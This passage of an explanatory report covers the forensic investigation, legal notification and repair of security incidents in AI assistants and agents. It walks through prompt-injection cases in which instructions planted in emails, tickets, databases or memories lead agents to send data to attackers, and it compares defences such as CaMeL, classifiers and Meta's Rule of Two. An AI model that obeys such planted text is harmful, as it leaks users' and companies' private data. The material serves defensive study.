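The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging most of these, but its identity field holds "a user or machine identity", and an investigator often needs both. When an agent works through its own account, the log should also record who started it. Even both identities may not be enough to find the source of a request. In Costello's ServiceNow test, an administrator started both agents, so a log of identities alone would point to the administrator. Investigators would need the retrieval record to trace the request to the ticket and its author.

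Companies that use a hosted assistant may not have all of these records. In the Copilot attacks that went through Bing or Teams, for example, only Microsoft could have logged the request to the attacker. Before an incident, these companies should find out which records their supplier keeps, how long it keeps them, and how quickly it will hand them over.

Investigators can use AI tools to search large logs, but the logs may contain the attacker's instructions, which would then reach another model. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target these forensic tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment. For the same reason, the insurer's investigators shouldn't paste the suspicious email into the company's assistant and ask what it means.

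### Why replaying a prompt may not reproduce the event

The Coalition for Secure AI tells companies to preserve the model's original output, because investigators may not be able to reproduce it. The software running a language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers.

Other things may have changed since the event. The supplier may have updated the model, or newer emails may have pushed the attacker's message out of the search results. A filter added after the event could block an answer that got through at the time.

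Failed replays are weak evidence that the attack didn't work. If the model follows the planted instruction one time in twenty, ten replays would all fail about 60% of the time, and the investigators would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. A successful replay shows that the attack can work under the test's conditions, but not that it worked in March. The investigators should use invented data and a harmless address, because a successful replay could otherwise send real claims to the attacker.

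The assistant's own explanation of why it opened the files cannot replace other evidence, because the model has no record of how it chose its earlier answer. It will generate a plausible explanation from the text in its context.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Investigators learn the most from the text of prompts and answers, but attackers would also most like to steal it. OWASP notes that storing prompts for analysis can raise privacy concerns. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* calls it a major privacy violation to put such data in a general audit log that administrators can read. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, adds that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could steal the data.

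A company can reduce this drawback by storing the text of conversations separately from the facts about them. It might keep the text for 90 days in a restricted store, and keep the time, account, document numbers, tool names and outside addresses for two years. Eighteen months after an incident, an investigator could then still establish that the assistant had opened claim 5,518, but could not read what the handler had asked. The two-year log still needs protection, because an outside address can contain stolen data and a list of documents can reveal that an employee is under investigation.

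The drawback is that without the old prompts, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the handler wanted the claim or a planted instruction caused the request. A company with very sensitive conversations might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it should do so deliberately. The Coalition for Secure AI advises setting retention aims when designing a system, which is better than learning the default retention setting after a theft.

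### The missing entries in Copilot's audit log

Even if a company had kept its Copilot logs, they could have been incomplete. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the expected audit entry. He describes the finding in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

Normally, the log shows that Copilot opened the file on the user's behalf. Korman found that this record was missing if the user asked Copilot to summarize the file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files unnoticed. The gap could also occur by accident, and Korman found it while testing a feature of his company's product that relied on the log.

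Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman says the audit log was empty, while Heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes information missing from audit events for files in SharePoint Online. If the last two are right, an investigator could still have seen when the employee used Copilot, but not which file it read. Heise's headline says Copilot "falsified" the logs, which is too strong for a fault that left information out.

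Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once and noticed by 10 July that Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the vulnerability "important", not "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem to Microsoft a year earlier. Heise's statement that Microsoft knew for months is fair if counted from Bargury's report, but the fix came only about six weeks after Korman's.

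On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. According to Korman, the company had explained that it assigns CVE numbers when customers need to act to stay protected, and that it would install this fix automatically.

Customers had no software to install, but they did need to revisit conclusions they had drawn from the log. The fix could improve future entries but would not by itself add the entries that Copilot had failed to write. If a hospital had concluded from the log that a departing employee never opened a patient's file, it needed to know that the conclusion might be wrong.

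Korman's argument for telling customers seems right. They couldn't judge how the gap affected their own investigations without knowing about it, and Microsoft was much better placed than Korman to estimate its size. In Microsoft's defence, the flaw didn't let anyone open a file they had no right to read, and nobody has published a count of the missing entries. Pistachio also benefits from interest in audit logs, because it sells a product that monitors for suspicious employee behaviour.

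Microsoft says it now logs Copilot interactions automatically for organisations that have auditing enabled. A company can easily check this by asking Copilot to summarise a test file in several ways and confirming that each request produces a complete log entry. It should repeat the test occasionally, because the fault Korman found gave no visible warning.

### What 90 days of logs can show about a two-year flaw

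Suppose the flaw in the insurer's assistant had been open for 730 days when the researcher reported it, and the insurer keeps its logs for 90 days. If the insurer closes the flaw and saves the logs that day, it can examine only the last 90 days, about 12% of the time the flaw was open.

The insurer searches the logs, finds nothing, and announces that it has "no evidence of access". The statement is true, but it says little about the two years. Suppose the investigators had thought there was a 20% chance that somebody had used the flaw on a single day, equally likely to be any of the 730, and that the logs would certainly reveal a theft on any day they cover. The clean search should lower their estimate only slightly:

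> (0.20 × 640/730) ÷ (0.20 × 640/730 + 0.80) = 0.18

Their estimate started at 20% and is now 18%. With complete logs for all 730 days, finding nothing in the same search would have lowered it to zero.

Logs are more likely to show a thief who returns repeatedly. A thief who used the flaw on ten days chosen at random would have about a 73% chance of appearing at least once in the 90 days of logs. But a thief may need only one visit, as when the Drift thieves exported Cloudflare's support cases.

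The assumption that an attack was equally likely on every day may also be wrong. If attackers learned of the flaw only in the last month, the surviving logs cover the days when an attack was most likely. An investigator who believes this should give a reason, such as the date a public web page first mentioned the address.

The gap grows if the insurer is slow to stop automatic deletion. If it closes the flaw on the first day but leaves deletion running for another 30, it will have logs for only 60 of the 730 days, and the unexamined share will rise from 88% to 92%. Even keeping logs for 180 days, as Microsoft does with audit logs of non-Microsoft AI applications, would leave about 75% of the period unexamined.

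An honest statement would say which dates the investigation covered, for example, "We examined all requests from 3 July to 30 September and found no unauthorised access. We no longer have records for the 21 months before that." McKinsey's statement about Lilli gave no such dates, which is one reason its finding is hard to weigh against CodeWall's claims.

### What the current guides offer

The main guides agree that companies should prepare for incidents, keep evidence intact, find the underlying cause and decide in advance whom they must notify. The guides disagree mostly about how much detail to give.

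Nelson and colleagues give the least guidance on how to investigate. They explain that incident response methods change so often, and vary so much between organisations, that NIST can no longer maintain them in a single publication. The document sets out what an investigation should establish, such as the sequence of events and the systems involved in each one, but it doesn't explain how to investigate a language model. It also recommends monitoring domain-name services, which would help with a theft like SalesBleed.

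Guides from OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI fill part of that gap, and both organizations present them as additions to ordinary incident response. OWASP's guide is better for deciding how serious an incident is. It scores several kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest score, so a severe data loss makes an incident critical even if the assistant keeps working. The coalition's guide lists log fields and gives advice on forensic copies, which makes it more useful for handling evidence.

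Neither would have helped much with the most common kind of flaw among the cases here. Five of the coalition's six sample playbooks deal with attacks on training data, prompts, memory or retrieved documents, and the sixth covers server-side request forgery, an ordinary web flaw. None covers an IDOR or a stolen connector token, so a team responding to McHire or Drift would have to go back to conventional guidance. The coalition omitted these deliberately, saying that others have already documented conventional response well, but a team that opens an AI guide because a chatbot is involved may not realise it needs a different one.

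The coalition also makes customers responsible for detecting incidents and suppliers responsible for the infrastructure that runs the model. Its description of this division doesn't cover who must keep or share the logs, an omission that matters most with a hosted assistant such as Copilot.

CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) mainly explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the US government and each other. It is useful once a company has something to report, but it isn't a manual for investigating an incident.

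NIST itself has asked, "Is the existing guidance sufficient?" The question appears in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon propose updating incident response practice for attacks on AI and treating harm from misuse or malfunction separately. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has also published a plan for extending existing incident response to AI. Building on existing practice seems sensible because many of these incidents began with an ordinary web flaw or a stolen token.

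### Which incidents a company must report

Notification laws have different criteria, so the same event may require the insurer to notify a data protection regulator but not its shareholders, or a business customer but no regulator.

| Duty | Who must notify | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, to the regulator | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
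| GDPR, to the people affected | The same organisation | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| US securities rules | A company listed in the United States | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does |
| Contract | Usually the supplier | Whatever the contract specifies | Whatever the contract specifies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | Generally 15 days after becoming aware, less for the gravest cases |

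The list isn't complete. The Coalition for Secure AI also names US health, financial and critical-infrastructure laws, the breach laws of all 50 states, and the EU's NIS2 and DORA rules, and tells companies to consult lawyers.

#### Personal data under the GDPR

Article 4(12) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. Because the breach can be accidental, it doesn't require an attacker. A fault like Asana's, which could show one customer's projects to another, would qualify if the projects contained personal data and somebody saw them. Because the definition includes alteration, an intruder who changes personal data can cause a breach without copying any.

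Access by a well-meaning researcher can qualify too, since the definition makes no exception for motive. This probably didn't matter in the McHire incident, because the five people whose details the researchers saw were in the United States, according to Paradox.ai.

A flaw that nobody used is not a breach under this definition, but the decision is harder when the company can't tell whether anyone used it. The insurer's search found no sign of a breach, but with 88% of the period unexamined, that doesn't prove that none occurred. The flaw alone doesn't prove that one did. The insurer has to weigh how easy the flaw was to find, how sensitive the data is and what the surviving records show, and write down its reasons.

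The 72 hours run from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not from when the breach occurred. In its Guidelines 9/2022, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, says an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. Suppose the insurer confirms at noon on Wednesday that three policyholders' details were leaked on 3 March. It should notify the regulator by noon on Saturday, even if it is still searching other mailboxes, because Article 33 lets it supply the remaining information in stages. If the details included medical conditions, it would probably have to tell the three people as well.

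Under Article 33, a supplier that handles data on another company's behalf must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then notifies the regulator, and the 72-hour deadline applies only to that notification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus, extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring customers to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches.

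#### Investors and customers

Listed companies in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

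The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. If thieves took a listed company's customer records through Drift, that company therefore had to consider its own disclosure, even though the break-in happened at Salesloft. A few leaked support tickets might not matter to investors, but the loss of a bank's entire customer list could. A flaw would rarely require disclosure on its own if there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

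Contracts can require notice where these laws do not. A leaked merger plan may contain no personal data worth reporting, but the client would want to know about the leak. OWASP advises suppliers to agree in advance with business customers on who should be notified, under what conditions and how quickly. The contract should cover faults in the records as well as data theft, since a fault like the one Korman found might not meet any of the legal definitions. It should also require the supplier to preserve logs once either side reports a problem. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft six days after the thieves exported its data. A customer that keeps logs for 30 days would by then have lost a fifth of the logs it held at the time of the export.

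#### Article 73 and the hiring chatbot

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A hiring chatbot can be high-risk because Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment, particularly those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, so a bot that only books interviews might be exempt. Olivia, the McHire chatbot, also checked applicants against basic requirements and directed them to a personality test. A similar system in the EU would probably count as high-risk, especially if it used the test to profile candidates, because the exemption doesn't apply to profiling.

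The Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main requirements, so lawyers could argue about whether its date also moved. Even so, a provider of a hiring chatbot is unlikely to have to report under Article 73 before December 2027, because the duty depends on the system being high-risk.

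Even then, a leak like McHire's might not qualify. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Only the last category could plausibly cover a data leak, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But the provider could argue that the missing ownership check was in an ordinary API and that the AI system had worked normally. A chatbot that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity would fit Article 73 much more clearly. The GDPR covers leaked applications more dependably, and it already applies.

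## Repairing the flaw and limiting the next one

A company can stop a leak without repairing the flaw that caused it. In Lilli, for example, a login requirement alone would have left the SQL injection flaw in place. Containment cuts off current access, repair removes the cause, and verification tests whether the repair works. A company that says it fixed a problem "within hours" could mean any of these, so customers should ask which.

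### Stopping the current access

After copying the evidence, the company should revoke the access the attacker is using. If the attacker stole a token, the company revokes it, along with any refresh token and any session the attacker may have started. It also needs a list of the keys it can't cancel itself, such as the API keys that Drift's customers had created in other services.

If the attack used a planted instruction, the company can switch off the connector or tool that sent the data and leave the rest of the assistant running. It should also remove the email or form entry from the search index. Deleting the original may not be enough, because an index usually holds its own copy of the text.

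An attacker with write access may have changed system prompts, settings, saved memories or indexed documents. The company should restore these from copies made before the intrusion began, which can be long before anyone noticed it. After an intrusion as long as the one at Salesloft, last week's backup could contain the attacker's changes. Rebuilding an index from the original documents is safer than restoring an old one, if someone first checks the documents for planted text.

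### Why the checks belong outside the model

The central rule for repair is that ordinary code outside the model must decide, on every request, what each user may read or do. A persuasive request can get a model to break a rule, but it can't change the result of a correct permission check. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that prompt injection in an agent with tools is an authorisation problem rather than a problem of bad content. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this principle, but the principle dates from the 1970s.

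Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. It has to run on every access, attackers must not be able to alter it, and it should be small enough to verify. McHire's API failed the first requirement. Access rules in a system prompt fail the second if an attacker can edit the prompt, and the model may not follow them even if the prompt is intact.

Suppose the freight company's account manager asks for client 1042's unpaid bills, and the model proposes a call to the billing tool. The server should take her identity from her login session, check whether she may see client 1042, and then run the call or refuse it. It must not accept a user name from the model, because an injected instruction could make the model supply the finance director's name.

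*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a furniture shop's chatbot. A customer might persuade the model to return somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to start a return, or by limiting the whole session to that customer's data.

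#### Records, tokens and agents

Developers should put the ownership check in one shared piece of code that every request for a record passes through. If each endpoint has its own check, a developer who adds a new endpoint can forget to include one. The shared code should refuse any request that no rule allows.

Each service should accept only tokens issued for it, which would have stopped a forum login token from working in ChatGPT. Tokens should also expire quickly. A thief who copies an access token that lasts 15 minutes can't use it for longer than that, but the limit doesn't help much if the thief also takes the refresh token, as happened with Drift. Refresh tokens therefore need stronger protection than access tokens, and the service that issued them can refuse requests from addresses the supplier doesn't use.

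An agent should have only the tools and records its job requires, a principle called least privilege. For example, an agent that handles web enquiries should have a tool that looks up one named company instead of a general query tool.

#### System prompts under version control

A company should treat its system prompt as code. Staff propose a change in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version, and a second person approves it before release. The running assistant has permission to read the prompt but not to change it. A scheduled program compares the prompt in use with the approved version and raises an alarm if they differ. Staff must wait for a review before they can reword an answer, but the company can see who changed what and restore the last good version in minutes.

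### Permissions before retrieval

Suppose an index holds 1,000 documents and an employee may read 40 of them. If a search for ten documents ignores permissions and picks at random, the expected number she may read is:

> 10 × 40/1,000 = 0.4

On average, more than nine of the ten documents are ones the user shouldn't see, and the model receives them all. It may quote a forbidden salary list or include figures from it in a summary without naming the source.

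Suppose an employee may read 40 of a company's 1,000 documents, and the assistant's search returns the ten best matches. The developers could remove the forbidden documents after the search and before the model sees them. That protects the data, but if her documents are as likely to match as the others, about 66% of her searches would leave the model with no documents at all. The search would have to fetch about 250 documents, on average, to end up with ten she may read. If the system applies her permissions first, it searches only her 40 documents and gives the model the ten best matches.

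Real searches aren't random. An engineer mostly asks about engineering documents, many of which she is allowed to read, so an unfiltered search would often do better than 0.4. It would do worse when she asks about redundancies or pay, when the mistake matters most.

The filter also needs current permissions. If the index copies them at midnight and a manager removes the engineer from a project at 9 a.m., the index will still list her as a member until the next midnight. Checking permissions again when the server fetches each document closes that gap. Neither check stops an attack like EchoLeak, which used the employee's own permissions.

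### Detecting bad text, checking output and asking the user

A company that wants an assistant to read outside text can try to detect malicious instructions, block data from leaving, or ask a person to approve each action. It can also limit the assistant's actions after it reads such text, though this takes more work.

#### Classifiers

A classifier scans incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack. It is easy to add because the rest of the assistant stays the same, but it may also block legitimate text that contains instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first or a supplier's request for a form by Friday.

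*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with 60 tasks in shopping, code management and daily life. In each task, the agent encounters at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The researchers combined these tasks with 28 attack goals to make 560 attack tests. When nobody attacked it, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks with no defence, none with ProtectAI's classifier, and 10% with another classifier called PIGuard.

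Meta's classifier, PromptGuard2, did not hurt the agent's task performance when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 21% of tasks, because the classifier discards a whole document when it detects an injection. With the classifier in place, 27% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38% without a defence.

More generally, researchers who adapted their attacks to a particular filter have defeated many of them, as Narisetty and colleagues report.

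#### Output filters

An output filter has a narrower job because it only needs to recognise certain ways data can leave, such as an image URL that isn't on an approved list. Ordinary code can do that without interpreting the text. The Copilot and Agentforce cases showed how such filters fail when they parse a URL incorrectly or allow a service that forwards requests. A filter on the displayed answer also can't stop an agent from changing a record or sending an email.

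#### Human confirmation

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think confirmation works fairly well for a desktop email assistant, because users who asked for an email to be sent may be willing to read it first. Confirmation is harder when someone is talking to a smartwatch, and it is close to worthless when an agent asks a non-programmer to approve a long series of system commands.

Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters. Ordinary software should therefore generate the confirmation window, remove such characters, and show the exact recipient and text instead of the model's description. The request must also go to someone the attacker isn't impersonating, because otherwise the attacker can approve it, as Costello did in the BodySnatcher attack.

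Confirmation prompts are most useful for rare, high-stakes actions, such as a payment to a new account, because users who are asked forty times a day learn to click "yes" out of habit.

### Six designs that limit the agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They write that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

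| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong permitted action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
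| Map-reduce | A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Falsify the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text, and other software runs it | Change the data the program handles |
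| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, which turns the message into a query |

An assistant might have to find this month's invoices among thousands of files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file and also sends the email, instructions in a single malicious file can make it send other files to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and reports only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can still pass as an invoice, but it can't add a recipient.

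These designs make assistants less flexible. An assistant that can only answer yes or no about each file can't also report that a supplier has changed its bank details. The action selector is even less flexible, because developers have to foresee every request. That may suit a shop's chatbot, which mostly handles orders and passwords, but a consultant's research assistant would lose most of its value.

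A fixed plan can also leave files exposed if it fixes only the commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker could still use those commands to find confidential files and move them to a public folder. The plan has to fix, or at least limit, the files and destinations too.

### Meta's Rule of Two

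Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a company can apply before choosing a design. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the three. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

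The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. The rule's third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it also covers destructive instructions, which the trifecta omits.

In Meta's example of an agent that manages an inbox, the designers could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, run it with no private data, or make a person approve each message to a new recipient. An inbox assistant needs private data to be useful, so they would choose between restricting senders and requiring approval. Similarly, a travel assistant may read the web and have access to its user's details, but it should ask the user before booking and open only web addresses that came from trusted sources.

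Meta defines a new session as one that starts with an empty context, so that text from the last session can't influence it. But an assistant with a memory can carry an attacker's instruction into the next session, as happened with CoSnitch in consumer Copilot. A company that applies Meta's rule should treat saved memories as untrustworthy input if outside text could have shaped them.

Meta accepts that the rule doesn't replace least privilege, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't prevent wrong answers. An agent that reads a false supplier email may still give its user the false bank details, even if it can't act on the email itself. Even so, a manager with no security training can apply the rule in ten minutes, and it would have flagged every product in which researchers demonstrated data theft by email or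 web form.

### CaMeL's two models and its interpreter

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL's parts work together. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing manager asks an assistant built on CaMeL to send the warehouse the delivery dates in a supplier's latest email.

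1. A privileged model, which sees the manager's request but not the email, writes a short program to find the message, extract the dates and send them to the warehouse.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the dates.
4. The interpreter stores the dates with labels that record where they came from and who may read them. The privileged model never sees them.
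5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies and allows or refuses the action.

If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the price list to a stranger, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only return something other than the dates, and the program has no step that opens the price list.

The labels handle another kind of attack. If the manager asks CaMeL to send a contract to the address given in the email, the attacker can supply that address without changing the program. A policy can block the transfer if the address came from outside text, or if the contract's label doesn't list that recipient as a permitted reader.

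CaMeL isn't designed to prevent false or misleading text, so the warehouse could still receive the wrong dates. It also trusts whatever the manager types, which is unsafe if she has pasted text from an attacker's website. Its designers also found side channels that can leak private information, for example when an error reveals something about the data that caused it.

Someone also has to write the policies, and each one takes effect only when the program reaches the action it governs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL may do a long analysis before it reaches the disconnection and blocks it. Their extension checks the whole program before it starts and shows the model which path breaks the rule, so the model can write a better program.

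### What the restrictions cost in tests

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and token use roughly determines what a company pays for the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's.

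Tests from 2026 are much less favourable. Li and colleagues point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, whereas every task in AgentDyn does. The table gives their results with GPT-4o, rounded to whole percentages.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
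| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool Filter | Switches off tools the request doesn't seem to need | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Fixes a plan, then checks any departure from it | 30% | 27% | 1% |
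| CaMeL | Runs a program written in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. An agent that does nothing can't leak anything, so the low attack rates at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of how well those defences distinguish good actions from bad ones.

The zero partly results from the test's design, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that a program written in advance can't handle. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out one way for a restricted agent to continue. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Three of the researchers had worked on DRIFT, which did best among the restrictive designs, but they had also worked on PIGuard, which did badly.

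*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a program before seeing the data. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL, so the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

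Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL's security on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran it. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36% and 25% of attacks succeeded without protection. No attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5, so the test could not show any benefit from CaMeL for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark uses a known set of attacks. A public competition gives a better idea of what determined attackers can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 13 leading models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt.

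#### When one protected agent instructs another

The attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the point where one agent gives another its instructions. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both followed their programs. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email.

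The ServiceNow ticket attack had much the same form. The researchers' repair gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. With this repair, no attack in the test succeeded, and the average completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. A company that buys protected agents from two suppliers and connects them with plain text would lose this protection.

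#### Partial versions and perfect policies

*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simpler adaptation of CaMeL, in which a gate checked an agent's system commands against a policy derived from the user's request. The gate had no measurable effect on the success of attacks. This finding applies only to the adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, but it is a reason to be cautious about products sold as "CaMeL-style".

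Progent checks each tool call against rules that a model writes for the task, and its results depend heavily on the setting. Its developers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, and the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to fool the rule-writing model succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. In *INFUSE*, an adapted Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of four models and did not measurably reduce successful attacks.

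The retest covers only eight tasks in each of three areas and one style of attack, and it has not been peer reviewed. The researchers concede that their attack may have failed because it was weak.

Another system, described in *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), let no attacks succeed on AgentDojo, even when the attacker could adapt. However, it was given the ideal rules for each task, called "oracle" policies. Working out those rules for thousands of real requests is most of the difficulty.

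#### Which tasks can an agent plan in advance?

How much a company gives up by using these designs depends mainly on how often its assistant has to read something before it can choose its next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is very unlikely for an email and calendar assistant, where the user's request normally determines the steps. Li and colleagues think tasks that require such reading are increasingly common.

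Both can be right because they concern different kinds of work. The steps for "Tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week" are predictable, even though the assistant must look up the names. The steps for "Return this broken chair" are unpredictable if the assistant has to learn from the seller's reply which form to fill in. A company can count how many of a few hundred real requests are predictable. If nearly all are, it can use a restrictive design and send the rest to a person.

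### Filters as an extra layer

Filters are easy to add without rebuilding the assistant, and the milder ones leave it useful. In Li and colleagues' tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spotlighting cut successful attacks from 12% to 4%, while task completion without an attack fell only from 60% to 58%. The two-thirds reduction in successful attacks is worth that small loss.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, also did well, completing 55% of the AgentDyn tasks and letting 9% of attacks succeed. *INFUSE* found that SecAlign was the only one of its added defences that measurably improved security.

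Relying on these layers is risky. Two filters that each catch 90% of attacks would together let through 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but the mistakes are usually related because a message that reads like ordinary business text may fool both. An attacker can also send many messages. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, attackers who could adapt succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues.

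Companies should therefore use filters to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, and set permissions as if some will get through. If a classifier flags an email, the system can let the assistant summarise it but switch off the tools that send messages or open other files, rather than delete the email. After a false alarm, the user then has to make only a few extra clicks and can still read the supplier's real instructions.

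### Testing the repair

Tests of a repair should repeat the original attack and also cover the whole type of flaw, because a developer may have blocked only that exact request. Someone who didn't write the repair should run the tests, using invented data.

| Repair | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Login or endpoint | Call every address in the API with no token, an expired token and a token meant for another service |
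| Ownership of records | Create two users in different teams and two customers, and try to read, change and delete each one's records as the others |
| SQL injection | Put unexpected text in field names and sort orders as well as values, at every endpoint that builds a command |
| Retrieval | Give a forbidden document a unique invented phrase, search for it, then check both the model's input and its answer; repeat after removing a user's access |
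| Revoked tokens | Try the old access token, refresh token and open session |
| System prompt | Try to change it with the assistant's own database account, and confirm that an altered copy sets off the alarm |
| Prompt injection | Plant harmless instructions in every kind of content the assistant reads, and try every way out, including pictures, links, files, code and messages |

An access check should give the same result each time, so one failed test proves that a flaw remains, but a model's answers vary, so one blocked attack is only weak evidence that a fix works. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 runs without a successful attack. That result applies only to the wording they tried, so they should also learn how the new defence works and have time to look for a way around it.

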